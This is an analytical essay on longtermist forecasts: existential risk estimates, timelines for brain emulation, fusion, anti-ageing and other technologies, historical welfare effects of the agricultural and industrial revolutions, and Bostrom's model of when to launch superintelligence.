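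Ord's AI figure is the product of two estimates he gave in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*: a chance of about 50% that we create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a chance of about 20% that we then lose control of the future. Surveys of researchers give some support to the first estimate, but the second is almost entirely his personal opinion.

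Ord warned readers not to treat the estimates as objective or precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his explanation that they are meant to "show the right order of magnitude", and raises the concern that readers may still rely on them too heavily. Read as Ord intended, the estimates can support the claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear war, since the two figures differ by a factor of a hundred, but they can't show whether AI is more dangerous than engineered pandemics, where the difference is only threefold.

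In his 2024 talk, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026, and a foundation that had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. He thought the changes in the risks from pandemics and AI were mixed. Scientists had produced COVID-19 vaccines within a year, compared with a previous record of ten, but governments had spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. Language models had learned a great deal about human values, but companies were racing to build more powerful ones. He gave no new estimates because none of the risks had changed enough to alter his earlier ones, which were heavily rounded.

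Thorstad thinks that many longtermists greatly overestimate existential risk. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) argues that Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics rests on very thin evidence. One of Ord's main arguments is that as biotechnology gets cheaper and easier to use, more people could cause a disaster, so it becomes more likely that one of them wants to. This is a good reason to think the risk is rising, but it doesn't show that the risk is anywhere near 1 in 30. Thorstad also claims that most experts consider the risk very low, but he cites only a few groups of them.

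His criticism applies beyond pandemics. AI, engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other risks from human activity make up about 98% of Ord's total, and none of the four has a historical record from which to calculate a rate. Both groups in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 well below Ord's 1 in 6, though his figure also covers catastrophes that leave survivors.

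Taken together with the expert surveys, Ord's estimates imply that a deadly engineered epidemic is much more likely than a nuclear war to lead to an existential catastrophe. A yearly risk of 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths comes to 26% over a century. At that rate, Ord's pandemic figure requires about a one in eight chance that a century with at least one such epidemic also includes an existential one. If the yearly risk were 1.5%, the chance would need to be only about one in 23. The same calculation for nuclear war, using the experts' forecast of a war that kills 10 million people, gives about one in 200. Ord may be right about this difference, since a disease can spread after its makers have lost control of it. But no pandemic on record has come close to ending civilisation worldwide, so the chance of an epidemic becoming existential is a matter of judgement.

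## Forecasts of other transformative technologies

Karnofsky's 2016 list of possible rivals to AI included catastrophes and several beneficial technologies. If one of these technologies arrived by 2076, the fifty-year claim could be true even if AI had less effect than expected. Many longtermists, however, expect AI to produce them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025) argues that AI would probably produce a century of technological progress within a decade.

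The basis for a date differs greatly from one technology to another.

| Technology | Basis for a forecast | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap solar power | Measured trend | Cheap storage and transmission |
| Longer lives through ordinary medicine | Measured trend | Better treatments for the diseases of old age |
| Whole brain emulation | Roadmap, no reliable date | A way to infer what neurons do from how they look |
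| Fusion power | Roadmap, no reliable date | A plant that produces affordable electricity |
| Much slower ageing | Possible in principle | A treatment that works in people |
| Large genetic enhancement | Possible in principle | Safe changes to very many genes at once |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Possible in principle | An agreed design |

### Whole brain emulation

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that behaves like a particular kind of brain, or a particular person's, for the same internal reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits. People could copy a working human emulation like any other software, so a cheap one would meet Karnofsky's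 test for transformative AI.

To emulate a human brain on a computer, researchers must record what neurons do in a living brain, map the connections in a dead one, and build a model that fits both. Nobody yet knows how much detail the model needs. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing to run it. On their faster projection of computing costs, the date was 2019 if simple models of neurons were sufficient, 2033 if the model needed detailed electrical behaviour, and 2111 if it needed individual molecules.

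Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned these uncertainties into a forecast by simulating 100,000 futures. In each one, the computer drew at random the level of detail required, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a path for computing costs, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would take. Emulation arrived when the slowest of the three requirements was ready:

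*T = max(T<sub>hardware</sub>, T<sub>scanning</sub>, T<sub>neuroscience</sub>)*

Among the futures in which emulation arrived, a quarter had it by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Drawing a straight line between the last two dates gives 69% by 2076. Including the 20% of all futures in which computers never became powerful enough lowers this to about 55%. When Sandberg used a different record of past computing costs, computers never became powerful enough in 51% of futures, and the same calculation gives about 37%.

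*Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that the model makes computing costs level off by about 2040. Sandberg later added a version without that floor and thought none of his alternatives changed the conclusions drastically. The neuroscience is the larger weakness, because the model assumes that researchers can solve the problem and relies on a guess about how long they will take. Sandberg says the results mostly combine his own guesses and that readers should take them "with a great deal of salt".

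Researchers have since made most progress on wiring maps, as the figures from Zanichelli and colleagues show.

| Animal | Neurons | Best wiring maps | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten complete maps | about half |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete adult maps | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | about 70 million | a cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | about a million |
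| Human | about 86 billion | a cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly unchecked | a very small sample |

The first map of a worm's nervous system, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. The cost has halved about every five years. Schons (2026) calculates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a map of a human brain would cost about $1 billion only if the price fell to one cent per neuron. Checking the map of a mouse neuron by hand costs about $1,000, so the price must fall 100,000-fold to reach one cent. If the cost kept halving every five years, that would take until about 2110.

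New tools may shorten the wait considerably. PATHFINDER, a Google program that traces neurons, reduces human checking about 80-fold. If the whole cost fell by as much and then followed the old trend, it would reach ten cents per neuron, or about $9 billion for a map of a human brain, in the early 2060s and one cent per neuron around 2080. These dates are rough because the trend is based on only two points, from different animals.

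Recording living brains is harder. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent this in mammals for the foreseeable future, because light cannot penetrate far into tissue and electrodes damage it. Researchers would have to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then apply what they learn to human brains, which they can only map.

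Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a human brain. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of normal speed. But they had to guess most of the wiring from a coarse brain scan. A model of a fly's brain from the same year used the real wiring and reproduced feeding and grooming, though it could not fly or learn.

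Schons, who led the 2025 report, expects a good emulation of an insect-sized brain within three to eight years. If that succeeds, his optimistic estimate is a mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one in the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He says the human date could be 20 to 50 years too early, which would move it to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away. These forecasts make human emulation by 2076 a serious possibility, but they do not justify a precise probability.

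The first human brain emulation would be generic, built from many people's data, and might have little effect on the economy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post written with help from an AI model, estimates that one emulation running at normal speed would need about 20,000 advanced AI chips. At that rate, 1% of the chips it forecasts for the end of 2027 could run only 50 emulations.

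### Solar power and fusion

The price per watt of solar panels has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Capacity therefore doubled about 17 times, and the price fell by about 27% with each doubling. If the pattern continues, another hundredfold increase in capacity would reduce the price by a further 88%.

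This is a strong basis for forecasting cheap panels but a weaker one for forecasting cheap energy, because a reliable supply also needs land, installation, cables and storage. If panels make up 30% of the total cost, an 88% fall in their price lowers the total by only 26%.

Very large increases in energy use would also require enormous construction. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that people use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that collecting the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would provide a hundred times as much. But by their own figure, a hundredfold increase would take 1% of all the sunlight. Panels that turn a fifth of the sunlight they receive into electricity would have to cover about 5% of the planet, an area nearly as large as Africa.

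Fusion power plants would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California obtained 3.15 megajoules from a fuel capsule after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. Engineers still have to build a plant that produces more electricity than it uses, makes its own tritium fuel and survives years of radiation. It must also compete with solar power, whose price may keep falling. Companies have announced dates for their first plants, but these are targets, since there are no working plants to extrapolate from.

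Waste heat limits the use of even clean energy sources such as fusion. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

### Ageing and genetic enhancement

Life expectancy in the world's longest-lived country rose by roughly two and a half years per decade for most of the period since 1840. The gains came mainly from preventing early deaths and treating disease, not from slowing ageing. An adult's yearly risk of death still doubles about every eight years. Halving that risk at every age would add only about eight years of life, because each person would face the risk of someone eight years younger.

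A treatment that slowed ageing would lengthen the doubling time. If the risk doubled every ten years from the age of 30, an 80-year-old would have the risk that a 70-year-old has today, and the advantage would grow with age. Some mammals already age far more slowly than people, so slower ageing is possible in principle.

Trials have produced little evidence that treatments can slow human ageing. Rapamycin, a drug given to transplant patients, makes mice live longer, but no trial has shown that any drug lengthens healthy people's lives by slowing ageing. In CALERIE, a two-year trial, volunteers cut their calories by about 12%. One blood measure of the pace of ageing fell by 2% to 3%, while two others did not clearly change. Nobody knows whether such a small change would lengthen life, and a trial to find out could take decades because enough participants would have to die to show a difference.

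The LEAP panel forecasts that American life expectancy in 2100 will be 95 with rapid AI progress and 85 with slow progress. Neither forecast assumes a cure for ageing. Life expectancy is about 79 today, so reaching 95 requires a rise of about two years per decade, which is slower than the historical record. A straight line from today's figure to each forecast gives about 90 by 2076 with rapid progress and 83 with slow progress.

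Genetic enhancement has a different problem, which is that it works one generation at a time. Parents who use IVF can already choose among embryos using a genetic score for a trait. The average gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo is approximately:

*gain = m × s × r / √2*

Here *s* is how much the trait varies between people, *r* is the correlation between the genetic score and the trait, and *m* is how far the best of several random draws lies above average. The formula divides by √2 because siblings differ less genetically than strangers do. With ten embryos, *m* is 1.54. For intelligence-test scores, *s* is 15 points, so a genetic score that explains 5% of the variation would give a gain of under four points, and one that explains 20% would give about seven. The real gain would probably be smaller, because genetic scores often predict differences between siblings less well than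 differences between strangers.

Such gains would not transform society by 2076. A child born in 2036 will be only 40 by then, and few parents use IVF. Larger changes would require scientists to edit hundreds of genetic variants safely, or to breed many generations of human cells in a laboratory. A Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, but he targeted only one gene. Drugs or brain implants could affect adults without the wait for a new generation, but no measured trend points to large gains in healthy people's abilities.

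### Atomically precise manufacturing

An atomically precise manufacturing machine would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into exact positions. In principle, it could make almost any stable structure, from computer chips to medicines, and it might also make new weapons.

The main evidence that some form of molecular manufacturing is possible comes from living cells, whose molecular machines follow genetic instructions to assemble proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that biologists might learn to engineer these machines, then gradually adapt them to build less natural things. But cells make a limited range of materials, mostly in water, and are far from being machines that can make almost anything. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that a mechanical assembler's "fingers" would be too large and too sticky to place individual atoms.

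Open Philanthropy's 2015 review found little agreement about whether atomically precise manufacturing was feasible, how to develop it, or when, if ever, it might arrive. Without an agreed design, nobody can measure how much of the work is finished, so any predicted arrival date, whether before or after 2076, is a guess.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort, measured by the number of people it would take to do the same work, grows about 25-fold. AI research effort grows this fast because each year the cost of running an AI of a given ability falls about tenfold, and companies have about 2.5 times as much hardware to run it on. AI adds little to total research effort while it is far behind people, but once it matches them, it accounts for most of the growth in the total.

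To turn research effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the research equation from growth theory, with *S* for research effort and *β* for how quickly ideas get harder to find:

*(1/A)(dA/dt) = αS<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>*

*A* is again the level of technology, and *α* is a constant. They set *λ* at 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 68%, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. They set *β* at 2.4, so each doubling of technology makes the next advance about five times as hard.

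To speed progress up tenfold at once, research effort must rise by a factor of 10<sup>1/0.75</sup>, or about 21.5. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40% a year, ten times its usual rate. The total increase over the decade is:

*21.5 × 1.4<sup>10</sup> ≈ 620*

MacAskill and Moorhouse round this to 600. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing when AI matches human researchers, and AI does not set off a feedback loop in its own development. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. The equation then gives more than 300 years of progress at today's pace. In their aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold a year.

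They recognise that thinking is only part of research. Experiments take time, and laboratories need equipment. They therefore raise the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold, which their conservative scenario still exceeds a thousandfold. They give three reasons why physical limits should not prevent a century of progress:

- Fast progress in mathematics, computing and simulation could raise the average even if medicine and particle physics stood still.
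- AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results.
- AI systems could specialise in science, master many fields and work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes.

Some forecasters expect robots to relieve the shortage of physical labour. If robots could build factories that make more robots, industrial output might double every few years or even months. People would have to build the first of these robots, so the change would start gradually.

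The most serious objection, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell and report in a footnote, is that some experiments must happen one after another. AI researchers would finish the work that they can do in parallel first, and after that extra researchers would mostly have to wait. To represent this, MacAskill and Moorhouse replace their equation with one in which the growth rate of technology depends on the logarithm of research effort:

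*(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ ln S*

They choose the units so that a small increase in effort today has the same effect as in the original equation. The two versions then differ enormously for large increases. The table leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

| Increase in research effort | Speed-up, original equation | Speed-up, logarithmic equation |
|---|---|---|
| 600-fold | about 120 times | 6 times |
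| 10,000-fold | 1,000 times | 8 times |
| 10 million-fold | about 180,000 times | 13 times |

The 13-fold speed-up occurs only at the end of the ten years. If effort grows fivefold a year, the speed-up averages about seven over the decade, which gives seventy years of progress rather than a century. Restoring the original allowance for ideas getting harder to find reduces this to about forty years. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case "no longer seems clear" on this version.

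The objection seems strong enough to remove the large safety margin in their argument. Better simulations could help by replacing some experiments, but nobody has measured how much research must happen in sequence. Even so, forty years of progress in a decade would be four times the present pace.

### Which technologies AI could bring forward

An average across all technologies is a poor guide to any one of them. A decade could bring a century's worth of progress in mathematics and software but only a few years' worth against ageing. The technologies in this section depend on physical work to very different degrees.

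AI might help most with atomically precise manufacturing, where researchers lack a good design and could test many ideas by simulation. It could also search for fusion designs and better batteries, but people or robots would have to build the plants. For ageing, AI could suggest drugs and predict their effects, but regulators and patients would probably want evidence that they work in people. If AI found a drug in 2045 and a trial took 15 years, people could start taking it in 2060, and its full effect on lifespan would still be unknown in 2076. Even with AI's help, genetic enhancement would take a generation.

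Schons doubts that AI will greatly accelerate brain emulation, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. The forum post on emulation and AI is more optimistic. It predicts that superintelligence would solve the tracing and modelling problems quickly but would still need at least six months, and more realistically over a year, for laboratory work, tests on mice and a human scan. Scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes. The two sources disagree about how much of the remaining difficulty is intellectual, but this matters little for forecasts of 2076 if superintelligence arrives by mid-century.

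The dates in MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depend on when AI matches human researchers. In one version of their paper, they call this fairly likely within "the coming years", but in the web version they give "the coming decade or two". Under the web version's wording, AI would match human researchers by about 2045, and the decade of accelerated progress would end by about 2055. Someone who expects AI to reach that level in 2100 can accept all the paper's equations and still expect no acceleration before 2076.

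### Counting AI only once

For the same reason, forecasts of technologies that assume transformative AI do not add independent support to the fifty-year claim. Suppose there is a 60% chance that transformative AI arrives early enough to bring other technologies forward by 2076. Suppose also that each of four technologies has a 50% chance of arriving by then with such AI and a 5% chance without it. Each one's overall probability is:

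*0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 32%*

The probability that transformative AI or at least one of the four technologies arrives is about 67%, seven percentage points higher than for AI alone. Most of each technology's 32% comes from futures that already contain transformative AI, so the four can raise the total only in the 40% of futures without it. In those futures, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the four arrives, assuming that their chances without AI are independent of one another. Treating AI and the four technologies as five independent chances would overstate the total at 91%.

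The solar trend and Sandberg's emulation model add more independent evidence, since neither assumes transformative AI. However, cheaper solar power may have a much smaller effect than an industrial revolution, and Sandberg's dates depend heavily on guesses about neuroscience. The forecasts that assume transformative AI are still relevant to the second premise, about size, because they describe what people might be able to build if it arrives.

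## What large transformations do to human welfare

Longtermists care about the technologies that AI might bring forward mainly because of their third premise, that the event can go well and leave people much better off. Only two precedents are comparable in size, the industrial and agricultural revolutions. The industrial revolution eventually made people far healthier and richer, but British workers gained little from its first half-century. The agricultural revolution seems to have harmed the average person's health for thousands of years.

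### Bones from the first farms

Evidence about welfare before the invention of writing comes mostly from skeletons. Hunger and repeated illness in childhood stunt growth and leave grooves in tooth enamel, while anaemia can make parts of the skull porous. In *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), Mark Cohen and George Armelagos collected studies from around the world, and most found that health worsened after people took up farming. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people began growing maize in the twelfth century, enamel defects became nearly 50% more common and signs of anaemia about four times as common.

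Height is harder to interpret because it also depends on genes, and farming often spread with migrants. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) allowed for this by comparing the measured heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. Relative to that prediction, early farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them. Heights recovered gradually over several thousand years, through the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages. After a further adjustment for ancestry, the difference between early farmers and hunter-gatherers was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

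James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that damaged bones can be a sign of survival. An illness that kills quickly leaves no mark on the skeleton, so farmers' bones may show more damage because more farmers lived through illnesses that would have killed a hunter-gatherer. Farmers may also have been shorter on average because more stunted children lived to grow up. The skeletons are reasonable but not conclusive evidence that farming made the average life worse.

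Farming also fed far more people, and world population grew from a few million to roughly 200 million by the time of the Roman Empire. Whether this made the world better depends on whether a larger number of worse lives can outweigh a smaller number of better ones, which philosophers dispute.

### Gains since 1800

Records of the industrial revolution are much better. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser looked for measures of well-being that go back to 1000 BC. Before about 1800, average life expectancy worldwide probably stayed between 25 and 30 years, nearly everyone lived in extreme poverty, and almost nobody lived in a democracy. By 2000, life expectancy was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak.

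The gains took a long time to build up. In the estimates Muehlhauser uses, output per person never rose much above $200 (in 1990 dollars) before 1800. It reached $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000, so more than 90% of the increase since 1800 came after 1900.

Muehlhauser found no long-run data on how happy people were or how well they got on with one another. He tried to estimate the share of people who were free from slavery, which he thought might be the best measure of political freedom, but gave up for lack of data. He uses war-making capacity as a proxy for technology, because a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can also move people and goods that fast. This is an odd way to measure welfare, though it measures power fairly well. He also assumes that the industrial revolution caused the later gains, but admits that this is "quite plausibly wrong".

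### The first decades in Britain

Muehlhauser's charts cover three thousand years, so a delay of fifty years hardly shows on them. It was most of a lifetime for the people who worked in the first factories. In a 2009 paper on what he called "Engels' pause", the economic historian Robert Allen compared British wages with output:

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
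| 1780 to 1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840 to 1900 | 90% | 123% |

In the first period, most of the gains went to owners of capital. Wages rose by only about 0.2% a year, too slowly for most workers to notice. In the second period, wages grew faster than output, and workers began to catch up.

Historians still argue about these figures. Charles Feinstein also found that working-class incomes rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s, but Gregory Clark's estimates show larger gains. In *The Hinge of Human History*, DeLong (2023) finds that, among a sample of cities that Allen and others studied, only Leipzig had workers who were substantially better off in 1870 than in 1730. He suspects that even the Leipzig figures may not measure the same thing in both centuries.

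Higher wages also did not make up for all the other changes. The University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* reports that life expectancy in Manchester in 1840 was about 25 years, some 20 years less than in rural Surrey. National life expectancy did not reach 60 until the 1920s. A 2022 LSE blog post notes that health improved more slowly than incomes up to 1850, and that researchers disagree about whether longer hours and greater inequality cancelled out the gains.

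Records of soldiers and convicts suggest that men born around 1850 were shorter than men born in the 1820s. The World Economic Forum's *Did the industrial revolution make people shorter?* (2015) mentions unhealthy cities and hard work in unpleasant conditions among the costs of industrialisation, and either could stunt a child's growth. But Howard Bodenhorn and colleagues have argued that as civilian wages rose, tall and healthy men had less reason to join the army, so recruits could have become shorter while the population did not. Mortality figures don't depend on who enlisted, and they clearly show that death rates were high in the factory towns.

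If transformative AI arrived in 2050 and its benefits spread as slowly as those of the industrial revolution, many people alive at the time would die before they gained much. Explosive growth could shorten the wait, but wages could still stagnate as long as the owners of the machines kept the proceeds.

### People and animals left out of the averages

British wage figures also exclude most of the people the industrial revolution affected. By the late 1850s, about three quarters of the cotton used in British mills came from the American South, where enslaved people grew it. Industrial demand made slavery more profitable and increased the number of people enslaved in the United States, which rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Britain freed the slaves in most of its colonies in the 1830s and compensated their owners, but its mills kept buying American cotton until the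 Civil War.

Most colonised people waited much longer than British workers for any benefit. By Angus Maddison's estimates, income per person between 1820 and 1950 quadrupled in Britain but rose by only 16% in India, which had a much larger population. Historians disagree about how much of India's stagnation British rule caused.

Farmed animals have probably done worst. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten per person, and raise most of them in crowded industrial farms. None of Muehlhauser's measures counts this as a loss. His measure of energy use includes livestock feed, so a larger meat industry makes humanity look better off. Anyone who gives real weight to animal suffering could accept all the evidence about human progress and still doubt that the industrial revolution has so far made the world better.

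### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known account of what AI could do for human welfare is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He assumes "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Each copy can work alone for days or weeks, at 10 to 100 times human speed.

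Amodei expects such AI to produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. By the end of that time, he thinks people might have:

- prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases
- a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths
- cures for most genetic diseases and most mental illness, and prevention of Alzheimer's
- a lifespan of about 150 years

He says that experiments, missing data and human institutions will limit what intelligence can achieve, so he expects a century of progress to take a decade rather than a year. His forecast therefore resembles MacAskill and Moorhouse's and has the same weakness: some experiments must happen one after another.

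Amodei's boldest figure is a life expectancy of 150. He argues that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, so a compressed century could double it again. But the first doubling came largely from preventing early deaths, and a second would require slowing ageing. His figure is also far above the 95 years that the LEAP experts forecast for Americans in 2100.

Amodei is less confident about poverty. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing economies grow by 20% a year, half of it from better economic decisions and half from new technology. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa was about $2,000 when he wrote. Ten years of 20% growth would raise it to about $12,400, roughly China's level:

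*$2,000 × 1.2<sup>10</sup> ≈ $12,400*

No large economy has ever grown that fast for a decade. Amodei also sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace unless people work to make it do so. His essay describes what could happen if people manage the dangers of AI, but he does not say how likely that is.

### Digital people

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), Karnofsky describes how people might benefit from living as whole brain emulations in virtual worlds. They would not have to age or fall ill, and a backup could restore anyone who died in an accident. They could run faster than biological people, so a digital person might live many years in one calendar year. A digital person facing a hard decision could make copies of themselves, have each try a different option, and learn from the results.

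Karnofsky thinks that digital people would be conscious if they worked in the same way as ordinary people, so their treatment would matter as much as anyone else's. The technology could give billions of people almost complete freedom. It could also make slavery cheaper than it has ever been, because digital people would be much easier to control. Whoever ran the computers could copy a person without consent, erase their memories or reset anyone who rebelled. A government of digital people could also make its rule permanent by programming the environment to prevent change.

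Most digital people would be new people rather than existing people with better lives. A longtermist who thinks it is good to create happy people would say they add greatly to the value of the future, but they would do little for someone alive today unless that person could become one.

### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deliberately considers only people alive now. He compares building superintelligence with risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day. His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy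 when:

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This is true for any risk below about 97%. The threshold is that high mostly because the gain in lifespan is huge. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The choice is usually when to launch, not whether to. Suppose that safety research steadily lowers the risk. Waiting makes a launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. Let *m<sub>0</sub>* be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40 in the model), *m<sub>1</sub>* the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *s* the continuous rate at which the risk falls. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to:

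*(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + s)*

The second column below comes from this formula, and the waiting times are from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait, starting from 20% risk | Wait, starting from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
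| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Under the model, when safety research is slow, it is optimal to launch at high risk because waiting does little to reduce that risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, it is optimal to launch with a nearly one in five chance of killing everyone.

This figure depends heavily on the assumed death rate. At a constant rate of 1/40 a year, about 200 million people would die in the first year of waiting. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Using 0.75% in the formula lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to 6%. If the starting risk is 20%, it also lengthens the wait from eight months to about eleven years. Because the death rate among people alive now will rise as they age, the true wait would be somewhat shorter than eleven years, but still much longer than eight months.

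A simple count of deaths gives a similar result. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 83 million expected deaths, as many as ordinarily occur in 16 months. A year's delay would therefore be expected to save at least as many lives as it loses if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.75 percentage points.

Other assumptions also change the model's results. If people value future years 3% less for each year they must wait, and safety research makes no progress, a 50% risk is never worth taking. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best option in the model is to launch immediately at the same risk.

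Bostrom's most practical suggestion is to develop superintelligence quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it widely. Researchers could then test the real system, and he expects safety to improve quickly for a few months and then more slowly. But he warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programmes. His plan also requires developers to stop just when the commercial and military rewards are greatest.

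Some people would gain much more than others from an earlier launch of transformative AI. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch, while people who are young and comfortable have less reason to hurry. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier date. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom, who is 58, nevertheless calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

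Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made two main objections. The first was that people alive now care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to live and humanity to continue, so extinction would be worse for them than their own deaths combined. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies and did not endorse that view all things considered. The second objection was that the model includes only success and death. If a small group controlled superintelligence, many people might end up in permanent servitude, which could be worse than dying. Even a small chance of this could outweigh a large gain in lifespan.

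Bostrom acknowledges in a reply to a commenter that progress in ordinary longevity medicine would also weaken the case for haste. A treatment that slowed ageing would let people wait for safer AI without losing their chance to benefit from it. Longtermists have a further reason for patience because they also count future people. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it reduces existential risk.

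### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has asked researchers how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humanity in the long run. Respondents assign each of five outcomes a probability, and the probabilities total 100%.

| Long-run outcome | Median, 2016 | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing | 20% | 10% | 24% |
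| On balance good | 25% | 20% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 15% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 14% |

Medians do not add up to 100%, so the means are more useful for comparing outcomes. In 2022, researchers on average gave a 50% chance to the two good outcomes together, including 24% to an extremely good one.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one. Most respondents therefore think AI could turn out very well or very badly, and disagree mainly about how likely each is.

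Researchers have also estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio reports that their median estimate rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the December 2024 survey, when the mean was 18%. About a quarter of researchers put the chance at 25% or more. In the much smaller Cybernews poll of October 2026, which Playtech describes, 48.5% of researchers expected AI's long-term effects to be good and 29% expected them to be bad.

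These answers support the claim that powerful AI can turn out well, but they give much less support to the claim that it normally brings great benefits. Researchers have no special knowledge of how societies share wealth, which may matter as much as anything they know about AI.

### Benefits that depend on ownership and politics

A new capability comes closest to improving welfare on its own when the benefit is an idea that people can easily copy, such as a proof or the design of a vaccine. Even then, someone must pay to make and deliver any product based on it. Effective combination treatment for HIV became available in 1996 and cost more than $10,000 a year. By 2002 only about 50,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving it, although tens of millions were infected. Treatment spread after generic manufacturers cut the price to a few hundred dollars and foreign governments agreed to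 pay.

| Projected benefit | What capable AI could supply | What else people would need |
|---|---|---|
| Cures and vaccines | Designs, predictions and faster research | Trials, factories, and money to reach the poor |
| Higher incomes | Much greater output | Wages, shares in the machines, or transfers |
| Good digital lives | Working emulations | Legal rights, and limits on whoever runs the computers |
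| Freedom and peace | Better advice, but also better surveillance and weapons | Governments that people can remove |

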